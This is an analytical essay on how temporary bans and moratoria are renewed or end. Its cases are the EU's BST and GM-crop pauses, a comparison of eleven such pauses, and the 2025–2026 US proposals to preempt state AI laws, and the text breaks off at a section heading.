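By the 1980s companies were using recombinant bacteria to make products for farms as well as hospitals. One was bovine somatotropin (BST), a hormone that cows produce naturally and that farmers inject, normally every two weeks, to get more milk. The European Community suspended its use by law in 1990, and the European Union (EU) banned it permanently from 2000. European governments also stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops from 1998 to 2004, but never passed a law to do so.

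### An eight-month ban that lasted almost ten years

The American company Monsanto began seeking European approval for its version of BST in 1987. The Community's veterinary medicines committee was still reviewing it in April 1990, when the Council, where national ministers vote on laws, told member states not to allow the use of BST on dairy cows until the end of the year.

| Decided | New expiry date | Main reasons given |
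|---|---|---|
| April 25, 1990 | December 31, 1990 | Effects of BST not clear enough |
| February 4, 1991 | December 31, 1991 | Studies needed more time |
| February 10, 1992 | December 31, 1993 | Studies unfinished, especially on animal health; fit with other Community policies |
| December 1993 | December 31, 1994 | Time to consider a long-term ban and watch American experience |
| December 20, 1994 | December 31, 1999 | Practical tests and more evidence on udder infections |
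| December 17, 1999 | None (permanent) | Animal welfare |

Ministers agreed the first two extensions five and six weeks after the ban had expired. The gaps had little effect, because a company still needed a licence to sell BST. Governments also had a "gentleman's agreement" to leave their national rules on BST as they were, according to the *Council Decision of 4 February 1991* (Council of the European Communities, 1991). The same decision widened the ban to cover the sale of BST as well as its use.

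The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 10 February 1992* (1992) gave a partly scientific explanation, that researchers had finished only some of their work. Ministers also wanted to discuss whether BST was consistent with other Community policies. The trade publication BioWorld reported that the European Commission, which proposes Community laws, had warned that extra milk might conflict with the Common Agricultural Policy, the Community's system of farm support. The Commission also feared that worried consumers would buy less milk.

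### Milk quotas and the case against a useful drug

The Community had limited milk production by quota since 1984, because guaranteed prices had encouraged farmers to produce far more than people bought. Under a quota, a drug that raises yields mainly reduces the number of cows needed. If every cow gave 10% more milk, farmers could fill the same quota with about 9% fewer cows, and some small farms would probably close.

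This argument became more important as the regulatory objections to BST weakened. In January 1993 the Community's veterinary medicines committee concluded that protecting public health did not require a limit on residues of Monsanto's hormone. British advisers had also seen no hazard to people who drank the milk, but they had doubts about the welfare of treated cows and would not recommend a licence. Hansard's *Bovine somatotropin*, from the British Parliament's official record, reports that two companies appealed with new evidence and that Britain's Medicines Commission advised, also in January 1993, that BST met the legal tests of safety, quality and efficacy.

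Six months later the European Commission nevertheless recommended banning BST for at least seven years. Wilkie (1993), in *Europe in Action*, reported that the Commission feared BST would bankrupt small dairy farmers. It also thought that shops could not label milk so that people could avoid BST, and that nobody could properly enforce safeguards for cows on working farms. Until then, European regulators had judged new products only on safety, quality and efficacy. An industry representative warned that companies would not invest if approval also depended on whether officials thought a product was needed.

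The Commission wanted the ban to last as long as milk quotas, which were due to end in 2000. Ministers first extended it by only a year, partly to see what happened in the United States (Hansard, 1994). In December 1994 they added five years as part of a compromise that also covered farm payments and new trade rules. Britain and Denmark voted against the BST extension (Council of the European Union, *Meetings and press releases 12-22 December 1994*, 1994). A British minister later told Parliament that it was "without scientific justification" (Hansard, 1995).

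European judges also saw the ban as a matter of farm policy. In 1997 the Commission refused to classify Monsanto's BST as needing no residue limit, because the ban already prevented its sale. A lower EU court annulled that refusal in 1999. The European Court of Justice's *France v Monsanto Company (anciennement Pharmacia Corporation) and Commission* (2002) recounts the lower court's reasoning that the residue rules existed to protect public health, whereas governments had introduced the moratorium "for socio-economic reasons". The lower court added that a moratorium is by definition temporary, so a company could reasonably prepare for its end.

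The 1994 extension allowed member states to run limited tests of BST on farms under veterinary supervision, and the Commission was to report on them by July 1998. But farmers who took part could not sell the animals or the milk, according to a later BioWorld report, so they had little reason to volunteer. No member state was running a trial in February 1996 (Hansard, 1996), and by the end of 1999 the Commission had received no information on any trials.

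### Cow welfare and human health in 1999

Two EU scientific committees reviewed BST in March 1999, nine years after the ban began. The 18 members of the animal-welfare committee concluded unanimously that farmers should not use it, according to CORDIS's *Committee votes for ban on BST*. They found that BST increased foot problems and mastitis, a painful infection of the udder, and that it could harm reproduction and cause severe reactions at the injection site.

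The other committee, the Scientific Committee on Veterinary Measures relating to Public Health, considered human health and reached a less definite conclusion. Its *Report on Public Health Aspects of the Use of Bovine Somatotrophin* (1999) found little danger in BST itself, because the hormone does not act on human cells and pasteurisation inactivates it. The committee was more concerned about IGF-I, a growth factor that is identical in cows and people. BST raised the amount of IGF-I in individual cows' milk by 25% to 70%.

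For that increase to cause cancer, IGF-I from milk would have to survive digestion, raise the level in a person's blood or gut, and make tumours more likely. The committee had some evidence for each step. In adult rats, for example, the milk protein casein greatly increased the amount of IGF-I that reached the blood. In one study of premenopausal women, those with the most IGF-I in their blood had 2.3 times the breast cancer risk of those with the least, though the plausible range ran from almost no difference to about five times the risk. But nobody had shown all three steps happening in people who drank milk from treated cows. Everyone in the cancer studies had consumed dairy products from untreated cows, and high IGF-I might have been a sign of cancer risk rather than a cause.

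The Scientific Committee on Veterinary Measures relating to Public Health therefore left open whether BST changed the risk. It also warned that more mastitis would lead to more antibiotic use, which could leave residues in milk and encourage resistant bacteria. A joint expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies had reviewed BST a year earlier and seen no need for a numerical limit on residues. In its review, published by the International Programme on Chemical Safety, the committee also considered whether BST might hasten mad cow disease.

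The Council based the permanent ban on BST's effects on cows, for which the evidence was stronger. A 1998 EU directive had already shifted the burden of proof. It barred farmers from giving animals any substance that was not for treating or preventing disease, unless studies or experience showed that it did not harm them. BST's only purpose was to increase milk production, and the animal-welfare committee had found that it harmed cows. The British government changed sides and supported the ban because its own veterinary advisers had also found "severe welfare problems" (Hansard, 1999).

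Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 17 December 1999* (1999), companies may still make BST in the EU for export. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* also confirmed that the ban would not affect dairy imports, so Europeans can eat cheese made from the milk of treated American cows. Those exceptions would make little sense if the ban were meant to protect consumers. They also limit how much the ban protects animals, since European factories can supply BST for cows elsewhere.

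When the Commission proposed the permanent ban, Commissioner David Byrne said scientific advice supported a ban that was by then almost ten years old, according to a Reuters report republished by IATP, an American farm policy group. His claim overstates how consistent the reasons had been. There was concern about cows from early on, but ministers kept BST off the market for nine years before they had a settled scientific case for doing so. The ban has also lasted longer than the milk quotas, which the EU abolished in 2015.

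### The American pause of 90 days

The US Congress also paused BST, but only for 90 days after the FDA approved Monsanto's product in November 1993. Federal officials used the time to study the hormone's likely economic effects, and Monsanto started selling it in February 1994. Later in the decade, American farmers were regularly injecting an estimated 15% of dairy cows, according to Farmers Weekly's *Welfare group calls for ban on cattle hormone*.

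The FDA also recognised that BST raised the risk of mastitis, and Monsanto warned farmers about it on the label. American and European regulators therefore disagreed less about the facts than about whether more milk justified the harm to cows.

Twenty years of sales in the United States produced evidence about the hormone's safety that Europe could not gather under a ban. The Cattle Site's *Review Confirms Human Health Safety of Somatotropin for Dairy Cows* describes a review by the animal scientists Robert Collier and Dale Bauman, who found no adverse effects on human health. This makes a large danger unlikely, but a small one would be hard to detect because dairies mix milk from many farms and few people know whether they drank milk from treated cows.

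### How GM approvals stopped without a law

The pause on GM crops began as a refusal to complete an existing approval process. A company that wanted to sell a GM crop applied to one member state, which assessed the risks. If that country was in favour but others objected, the Commission drafted a decision and national governments voted on it. Companies got approval this way for several crops, including maize that makes its own insecticide, but the last approvals under this system came in October 1998.

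In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Approval needed 62 of the 87 weighted votes in the Council, and the five held 30, enough to prevent it on their own. Seven other governments promised a cautious approach and wanted proof that a product would not harm health or the environment.

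These declarations did not change the law. The Commission could still approve a product on its own if ministers failed to decide, but it was reluctant to overrule so many governments and stopped putting most applications to a vote. A single country could also hold up a product after the vote. France, for instance, withheld its final consent for two types of oilseed rape that the Commission had already approved.

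Because the pause had no legal text, it had no expiry date. Unlike the BST moratorium, it did not need a majority of ministers to renew it, and companies had no decision to challenge in court. The pause could end only when enough governments, or the Commission, changed their behaviour.

### Labels, traceability and the first new approval

The EU tightened its risk assessments in 2001, but the opposing governments still wanted labelling and traceability. Two regulations adopted in 2003 required both and applied from April 2004.

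Under these rules, the European Food Safety Authority assesses each GM food or feed, and companies must renew each approval after ten years. Businesses must label food made from a GM crop even if processing has removed all the altered DNA, as in refined oil. They need not label an ingredient if GM material makes up no more than 0.9% of it and its presence is accidental or unavoidable. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed also need no label. Each business in the supply chain must tell the next one that a product is GM and keep records for five years.

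The Commission ended the stoppage in May 2004 by approving imports of a GM sweetcorn for food. It acted alone because ministers had again failed to agree. In later cases, too, there were usually too few votes among governments either to approve or to reject a product, and the Commission approved it by default. The new rules met the five governments' condition, but governments still did not agree on GM products.

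### What the WTO panel decided

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003. The EU argued that it had no moratorium and that individual applications were taking time. A WTO panel rejected this argument in September 2006. It found that a general halt on approvals had lasted from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. It also found that the halt had caused "undue delay", which the WTO's agreement on food safety and plant health forbids. The panel found such delays for 24 of the 27 products in dispute.

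The EU had defended the delays by pointing to evolving science and to the laws it was preparing. The panel accepted neither as a reason to leave applications undecided. A government that lacked enough evidence could refuse a product, or approve it for a limited time or with conditions. The ruling thus allowed governments to be cautious but required them to make a decision that others could examine.

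The panel treated the general halt as a way of running the approval procedure, rather than as a safety measure that needed its own scientific basis, and did not rule that the halt lacked a proper risk assessment. It also did not decide whether GM products were safe or equivalent to conventional ones, or rule that the EU's approval system was illegal. By then the EU had resumed approvals, so the panel asked it to correct the general halt only to the extent that the halt still existed.

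### National bans and the right to opt out

The panel took a stricter view of nine bans that six countries had imposed on particular GM products after the EU approved them. EU law allowed such "safeguard" measures if a government had new reasons to suspect a risk. The EU's scientists had reviewed the governments' reasons and found no cause to change their own earlier assessments. The panel therefore found that the bans were not based on a proper risk assessment.

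This ruling did not persuade other member states to enforce EU approvals. In June 2005, while the case was still running, ministers had rejected Commission proposals to make five countries lift eight of the bans, and they later voted to protect other bans. Governments that wanted no GM crops had to keep claiming new evidence of danger, even when their objections were really about farming or public opinion.

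A directive of March 2015 gave member states a more direct way to stop the cultivation of an approved GM crop. They can ban it for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, provided these do not conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment, or ask the company to exclude their territory from the approval. By October 2015, 17 countries and four regions had asked for exclusions. The directive covers only cultivation. The Commission proposed a similar right over GM food and feed, but the European Parliament rejected it because it could have divided the single market.

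### Better rules or lasting exclusion

Defenders of the stoppage can point to its results. The governments behind it set a condition for lifting it, legislators met that condition within about four years, and approvals resumed the month after the new rules took effect. The rules gave shoppers labels and officials a way to trace and recall products. The EU has since approved dozens of GM crops for import, and its farmers feed their livestock large amounts of GM soya.

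For European farmers, however, a pause that was meant to last until better rules arrived has become something close to a permanent exclusion. The only GM crop they grow commercially is an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain, which the EU approved in 1998, before the pause began. The EU approved one more crop for planting in 2010, a potato for industrial starch, but the developer withdrew it from Europe in 2012 and a court annulled the approval the next year.

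The stoppage was probably not the main cause of that exclusion. Many consumers already distrusted GM food in the late 1990s, after the mad cow crisis, and supermarkets were removing GM ingredients before the EU had its new rules. Labelling then gave manufacturers another reason to avoid those ingredients, since a label might drive customers away. But the years without approvals discouraged companies from developing GM crops for European farms and left few farmers with GM crops to defend.

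### The law on gene-edited plants

Newer techniques reopened the argument. Breeders can use targeted mutagenesis to change a plant's DNA at a chosen point, or cisgenesis to add a gene from the same species or a species it can breed with. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants from new mutagenesis techniques fell under the GM rules, even though older methods that alter DNA at random with radiation or chemicals are exempt.

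The Commission proposed a separate law in July 2023, and the EU adopted it on June 17, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* divides the plants into two categories, as Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify this, the EU will treat them like conventional plants, so governments will not be able to use the 2015 opt-out against them. Plants with more complex changes fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation under GM rules. At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1.

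For category 1 plants, the EU has moved closer to the American practice of regulating the product rather than the technique, but it has not done so for older GM crops. *Review 606* from GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM food, notes that the industry has failed to roll back the restrictions on those older crops.

The new law entered into force on July 16, 2026, but most of it will not apply until July 17, 2028. *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants* (Brunton, 2026) lists three articles that already apply. According to the European Commission, gene-edited plants remain subject to the existing GM rules until the rest of the law takes effect. Meanwhile, the Commission must set out what information companies have to provide and how officials will verify category 1 plants. It took evidence on these rules until September 28, 2026.

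*Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists questions the law leaves in dispute, including patents and organic farming. It also notes that the law offers no new route for gene-edited microorganisms or farm animals. A breeder who edited a cow's own genes to raise its milk yield would therefore still face the older GM rules.

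## How the pauses were extended, what was learned and what remained

The European ban on BST and the American ban on internet access taxes both began as short pauses and became permanent, while some other pauses ended within months. The table compares eleven cases. It counts a renewal only when a pause was extended to a new end date, not when it was made permanent.

| Pause | First term | Renewals | Total length | How it ended | Required study | What remained |
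|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US passenger-safety rules for spaceflight | 8 years | 9 | 23 years, if it ends in 2028 | Still in force | Reports on standards and readiness, from 2015 | Informed consent, voluntary practices |
| US taxes on internet access | 3 years | 8 | 17 years, then permanent | Congress made it permanent in 2016 | Advisory commission (1998), audit reports (2004) | Permanent ban, lawsuits over newer digital taxes |
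| Customs duties on digital transmissions | Until the next WTO conference | About one every two years | 28 years, with two early lapses | Lapsed in March 2026 | Work programme (1998) | Agreements among smaller groups |
| Full liability for US nuclear accidents | 10 years | 6 | 108 years, if it ends in 2065 | Still in force | Reports to Congress on renewal | Compensation fund shared by reactor owners |
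| Full liability for US Y2K failures | About 3½ years | 0 | About 3½ years | Expired on schedule | None | Nothing lasting |
| US ban on saccharin | 18 months | At least 5 | 14 years, until the FDA dropped its ban | FDA withdrew the ban in 1991 | Two scientific reviews | Warning labels until 2000, interim permission |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | None set | 0 | 7 months | Asilomar conference | NIH committee and a conference, both voluntary | NIH guidelines, local biosafety committees |
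| High-containment DNA research in Cambridge | 3 months | 2 | 7 months | City ordinance | Review by residents | City ordinance and committee |
| BST in Europe | 8 months | 4 | Nearly 10 years, then permanent | Ministers made it permanent in 1999 | Report on farm trials, due in 1998 | Permanent ban |
| BST in the United States | 90 days | 0 | 90 days | Sales began in February 1994 | Study of economic effects | No lasting ban |
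| New GM crops in Europe | None set | 0 | About 5½ years | Commission approved a sweetcorn in 2004 | None | Labelling and tracing rules, national opt-outs |

Congress renewed the spaceflight and internet tax pauses a total of 17 times, but 11 of those renewals added less than a year each. Each pause had three longer renewals, and the three for spaceflight supplied more than 13 of the 15 years that Congress has added to that pause's original term. The short renewals are weak evidence of what Congress thought about the pauses themselves, because their timing followed that of spending and aviation bills, and largely the same legislators passed several in a row.

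Even some of the longer renewals were not decided on their merits. Congress passed the three longer renewals of the internet tax moratorium as separate acts, but it put two of the three for spaceflight into larger aviation and defence bills.

### Why some deadlines passed without a renewal

Expiry dates put subjects on legislators' agendas. Gersen cites research finding that expiring laws significantly limited the agendas of about 56% of congressional committee chairs in 1992. An aide to the House Interior Committee, which had to deal with the Price-Anderson Act, told the researcher that "we are not the masters of our own fates".

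Even so, legislators tended to act when somebody was about to lose something, which could be long after the official deadline. Congress did not renew the bar on the FDA's saccharin ban until about the time the agency could have completed it. Nuclear cover and the BST ban were also renewed late, but the lapses had little effect. WTO members missed their 2026 deadline when no government was ready to collect duties.

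Spaceflight companies would also lose little on the day their pause expired, since the FAA would need years to write a rule. Yet that pause has never lapsed, most likely because Congress usually attached it to bills that had to pass on time. The internet tax moratorium fits this explanation. It lapsed twice while Congress was renewing it through separate acts, but never after Congress began attaching it to spending bills. A must-pass bill therefore protects a moratorium from accidental lapses as well as from a separate vote.

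The number of votes needed to keep a pause going also differed. A single objection could end the WTO pause. Congress had to pass a new law for each extension. European ministers needed only a weighted majority to extend the BST ban, so Britain and Denmark could not block the extension in 1994. The halt on GM approvals needed the least support. Governments with 26 of the 87 weighted votes could keep it going, as long as the Commission would not overrule them.

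A measurable condition can end a pause without another vote. The federal nuclear indemnity for large reactors ended once owners' contributions could replace it, and GM approvals resumed once the EU had adopted the labelling and tracing rules that the opposing governments demanded. The FAA's readiness indicators for spaceflight contained no such condition.

### Who gains from another renewal

Gersen offers a simple way to calculate what a temporary law is worth to those who benefit. Suppose that a pause brings an industry a benefit of *v* each year, and that the industry values a benefit one year away at a fraction *δ* of the same benefit today. A permanent law is then worth

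*v* + *δv* + *δ*²*v* + … = *v*/(1 − *δ*),

and a law that lasts *n* years is worth

*v*(1 − *δ*ⁿ)/(1 − *δ*).

If *δ* is 0.95, a three-year pause is worth 14% of a permanent one, an eight-year pause 34%, and a 23-year pause 69%. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on renewal, which gives the industry a strong reason to lobby for it. If the industry grows during the pause, *v* grows too, so the industry has more at stake at each renewal than at the start.

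A pause on a technology can also help sustain itself by limiting how many people want it to end. Few European farmers have ever grown GM crops, so few would gain immediately from lifting the restrictions. But competition can weaken support for a pause. Once aspartame reached the market in the 1980s, makers of diet drinks had an alternative to saccharin and less reason to defend it.

Legislators and lobbyists may also benefit from renewals. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that the constant threat of expiry lets Congress extract more from interest groups, including campaign money. The Tax Policy Center's *The Perpetual, Immortal, Eternal, Never-Ending Tax Extenders* describes a lobbyist in 1986 who was miserable after winning three permanent amendments for a client, because the client no longer needed him.

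Most industries would prefer a permanent law, so this differs from an industry simply getting what it wants. At the WTO, too, short terms served the governments that used the moratorium as leverage in negotiations, rather than its main supporter, the United States.

Kysar recommends a general presumption against temporary laws, but a weaker one for emergencies and experiments. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, found her case compelling for tax law but thought she applied it too broadly. The history of these pauses partly supports them. Congress used several early renewals of the Price-Anderson Act to change who would pay for an accident, whereas the internet tax renewals of 2014 and 2015 changed only the expiration date.

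### How often temporary laws survive

Research on temporary laws in general gives no single renewal rate. In December 2015 Congress extended all 52 tax provisions that had expired at the end of 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions that Expired in 2016 ("Tax Extenders")*. That year it also made a research tax credit permanent after renewing it 16 times since 1981, according to the Tax Policy Center's *What are tax extenders*. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* found that several American states had kept most of the agencies and statutes they had recently reviewed.

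In Israel, by contrast, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) found in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* that most of the temporary laws he studied had expired. Temporary laws had also risen from 3.5% of the laws passed by Israel's first parliament to 15.4% of those passed by its nineteenth.

Much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of law involved. Israel's first temporary law, passed in 1949, let the speaker of parliament stand in for the president during a trip abroad (Kotler Hadari, 2020, *The political turmoil*). Such a law can expire without a fight, but when a tax break expires, its recipients lose money. The American figure of 52 out of 52 also leaves out provisions that Congress had already dropped. Gersen mentions one for legal services provided by employers, which expired in 1992. He concludes that neither automatic renewal nor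 automatic expiry is the norm.

A temporary law may also be easier to pass. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that bills with expiry dates are more likely to pass. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that some Israeli legislators had supported a temporary law while saying they would oppose a permanent version. Because a temporary law's earlier approval serves as a precedent when it comes up for renewal, a measure that could not have passed as a permanent law may become one in stages.

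### Capture or reasonable waiting

Legislators may repeatedly renew a pause because those who benefit from it persuade them to keep it regardless of the evidence (capture), or because they still know too little to decide (reasonable waiting). *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) draws a related distinction between using temporary laws to regulate better and using them to overcome political opposition.

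While evidence is thin, legislators may renew a pause because they are captured by those who benefit from it or because they are waiting to learn more, so a renewal alone does not show which explanation is right. The best test is how they respond when informative evidence goes against the pause. Legislators who were waiting can be expected to change course, while captured ones can be expected to renew the pause anyway or find a new reason for it. If no such evidence arrives, it helps to know whether the beneficiaries tried to produce it or withheld it.

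Saccharin is the best example of reasonable waiting. Congress renewed its moratorium on the FDA's proposed ban for about one or two years at a time while researchers studied people who used the sweetener, and the FDA dropped the proposal after the human evidence became reassuring. But that evidence suited manufacturers and consumers, so we don't know how Congress would have responded to evidence of harm.

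The recent spaceflight renewals look more like capture. Congress extended the pause after RAND's researchers and the FAA had both supported moving towards rules, and the operators who wanted it to continue kept much of the relevant data to themselves. Neither RAND nor the FAA was wholly disinterested, and supporters of the pause can also reply that a few dozen flights are too few to learn from. But no plausible extension would produce enough flights to measure the risk, which is a reason to look for other kinds of evidence rather than wait three more years for more flights.

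The internet tax moratorium is also consistent with regulatory capture, although it benefited households as well as companies. The argument for protecting a young industry grew weaker, yet Congress made the ban permanent and ordered no new study after 2004. State governments, which bore most of the cost, had no vote in Congress.

Regulatory capture can also prolong a pause on a technology. Farm policy helped keep BST off the European market for nine years before ministers had a settled scientific case against it. "Capture" may be too harsh a word, because governments openly discussed the effect on farmers and could legitimately care about it.

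Neither explanation fits nuclear liability well. The legislature extended the law by 40 years at once, which it would hardly have done if it were waiting for insurers to build up a loss record. It also moved the cost of a large accident from taxpayers to reactor owners, which is hard to explain if the industry had captured the legislature.

### What people needed in order to learn

Researchers learned most when they had money, access to data and a question that evidence could answer. A legal duty to investigate was not enough on its own, and it was not always necessary. NIH paid for much of the research on recombinant DNA and could test the dangers in its own laboratories. The National Cancer Institute had the means to compare thousands of people with and without bladder cancer, and did so without an order from Congress.

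The FAA had many duties under the spaceflight law, but it lacked the companies' data and a definition of "readiness". Members of the WTO had not agreed on the meaning of the central term in its work programme, and European farmers had no financial reason to join the BST trials that the Commission was supposed to report on.

When there are too few accidents to study, engineers can look for faults that could lead to a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers did this at their plants, and spaceflight companies could pool similar information about their vehicles.

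Another difficulty, according to Gersen, is that people may behave differently under a temporary law than under a permanent one. Companies may rush to use a tax break before it expires, for example, which makes it look more effective than it would be in the long run, or put off costly changes if they expect the law to lapse. He therefore expects temporary laws to produce better evidence when they allow time for outside research, as the saccharin bar did. If the FAA is right that the absence of rules held back safety standards in spaceflight, slow progress on standards is a poor argument for extending the pause.

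Gersen also expects repeated renewals to make lobbyists more honest, because legislators can punish them later for misleading claims. To do that, legislators have to find out which claims were misleading, and this is difficult when companies hold the data.

Legislators also need the evidence before they vote. Texas has a standing commission that reviews state agencies before they expire, holds public hearings and recommends whether to keep, reform or abolish them. According to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026), the commission reviewed 13 bodies in 2024 and 2025, and the legislature adopted a substantial share of its recommendations. In Israel, Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari, legislators sometimes receive the data on the morning of the debate. He wants every temporary law to require a review of its effects and, if the government carries out the review, to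 specify which data to collect and how often to report.

But a formal review process does not guarantee a useful review. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002) reports that 36 American states had some form of sunset law by 1982, and that their results were mixed. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* concludes that such laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. The spaceflight pause has met neither condition in recent years.

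### What stayed in place

Temporary laws can have permanent effects because earlier choices shape later ones, a process called path dependence. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2013) proposes using temporary laws as a "nudge", a way to steer people's choices while leaving them free to choose.

Of the six supposedly temporary pauses on rules, only the Y2K Act ended with the suspended rule back in full effect. Most states never got to tax internet access, and the FDA never banned saccharin. Soon after the WTO moratorium lapsed, no government had announced plans for digital duties. Congress has kept the other two pauses, on passenger-safety rules and full nuclear liability.

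After the three technology pauses that lasted seven months or less, people were free to resume the activity. The two longer ones left BST banned in Europe and GM crops almost absent from European fields, although GM imports resumed. The length of a pause may help explain its effects, but governments may have kept some pauses short because the underlying disputes were easier to settle.

Committees and procedures survived when people found continuing uses for them. Research institutions found such uses for local biosafety committees, and Boston's banks did for local approval of laboratories. Other arrangements, such as the FDA's interim permission for saccharin, survived mainly because nobody finished replacing them.

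### Selection and missing comparisons

Long moratoria are easier to notice and leave more records, so they are probably overrepresented among well-known cases. Suppose governments start 100 pauses every year, of which 90 last two years and 10 last 20 years. After a few decades, 180 short pauses and 200 long ones will be in force at any time. In a study of all the pauses then in force, more than half would be long, although only a tenth of all pauses started last 20 years.

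The eleven cases can therefore show how a moratorium lasts, but not how likely a new one is to last. Renewal is not inevitable, since two of the pauses, on Y2K lawsuits and on BST in the United States, ended on schedule.

Researchers also cannot observe what would have happened without each pause, and the closest comparisons all have flaws. Cyclamate remained banned while saccharin stayed on sale, but the two sweeteners had different scientific and legal histories. Some states kept their internet access taxes under the grandfather clause, but they had chosen to tax access before the moratorium and may have differed from other states in other ways. American farmers used BST while European farmers could not, but Europe also had milk quotas.

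Researchers can make stronger comparisons when many governments adopt similar laws at different times. Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes a study of American states from 1963 to 2022 by Ryan Quandt, who works at the institute. One method compares changes in states that adopted sunset laws with changes over the same years in states that had not. However, the study concerns the efficiency of state government, and a single national moratorium has no such comparison group. Nobody can observe how American spaceflight would have developed since 2004 under passenger-safety rules, so the industry's growth and accident record cannot by themselves show whether the pause helped.

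## US proposals to pause state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Supporters of a pause on state AI laws have cited the pauses on spaceflight rules and internet taxes as models. The first proposal, in May 2025, would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years and put nothing in their place. Later proposals covered fewer state laws and offered federal rules in exchange, but the main bill now before Congress has no expiry date. Congress had not passed any of them by early December 2026.

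### The ten-year bar and its removal

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing laws, including those already in force, that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would have exempted criminal laws, laws that made AI easier to use, and laws that treated AI like other technology. Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the provision would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

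Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but excludes provisions without a real effect on federal finances. The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, therefore made the pause a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Under a later version, a state that wanted a share of $500 million in new funds would have had to observe the pause for ten years. Senators and state officials disagreed about whether a state that broke the condition could also lose money from the existing $42.45 billion broadband programme.

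On June 29, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to cut the pause to five years. They exempted laws on child safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the compromise the next day, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole measure.

The pause was part of a must-pass bill, but senators voted on it separately because the budget procedure lets them propose an almost unlimited number of amendments. The pause had opponents in both parties. Forty state attorneys general had objected to the House version, and 17 Republican governors later asked the Senate to drop the pause.

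### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass the pause through the annual defence policy act, which Congress had used a year earlier to extend the spaceflight pause. Republican governors objected again, according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, and in early December House leaders left the measure out of the act.

President Donald Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so Trump directed federal agencies to use their existing powers. The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states. The Commerce Department was to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband funds from states that had them. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace state ones. A leaked draft of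 the order had described California's law on frontier AI as based on "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk.

Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, separately opposed the communications commission's effort, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports. The order has no expiry date, but any president can revoke it.

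In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a law overriding state laws that unduly burdened AI, and in particular stopping states from regulating how companies develop it. States would keep their child-safety and general consumer-protection laws, their zoning powers over data centres, and control of their own use of AI. The White House also recommended relying on existing federal agencies instead of creating a new AI regulator.

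### The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a new bill. According to Bullock, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. In June they released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which also covered subjects such as AI education and cybersecurity.

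For three years, the draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempted generally applicable laws, as well as rules on what happens after a company deploys a model. In return, developers of frontier AI would have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and submit to audits by licensed outside organisations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that penalties could have reached $1 million a day.

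Commentators disagreed about how many state laws the draft would have overridden. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* concluded that states could apparently still regulate the use and deployment of AI. Bullock expected a broader effect because courts often consider a law's effect as well as its wording. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. Courts might likewise strike down a state chatbot rule if a company could comply only by changing how it trained its chatbots.

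Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override parts of a Texas law against AI systems built to produce child sexual abuse material. He also listed a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* made the same prediction about the California law. Bullock was more concerned about the draft blocking laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

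The draft's main federal duties would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress did nothing, states would regain their powers, but federal law would no longer require developers to publish safety plans or undergo audits. Companies would therefore want Congress to renew the bar on state laws, while people worried about AI risks would want it to renew the federal duties. Each side could withhold its support to get what it wanted, as WTO members did after tying their customs moratorium to a work programme.

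The matching expiry dates would at least have forced Congress to reconsider the whole bargain. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI.

### The FRONTIER Act

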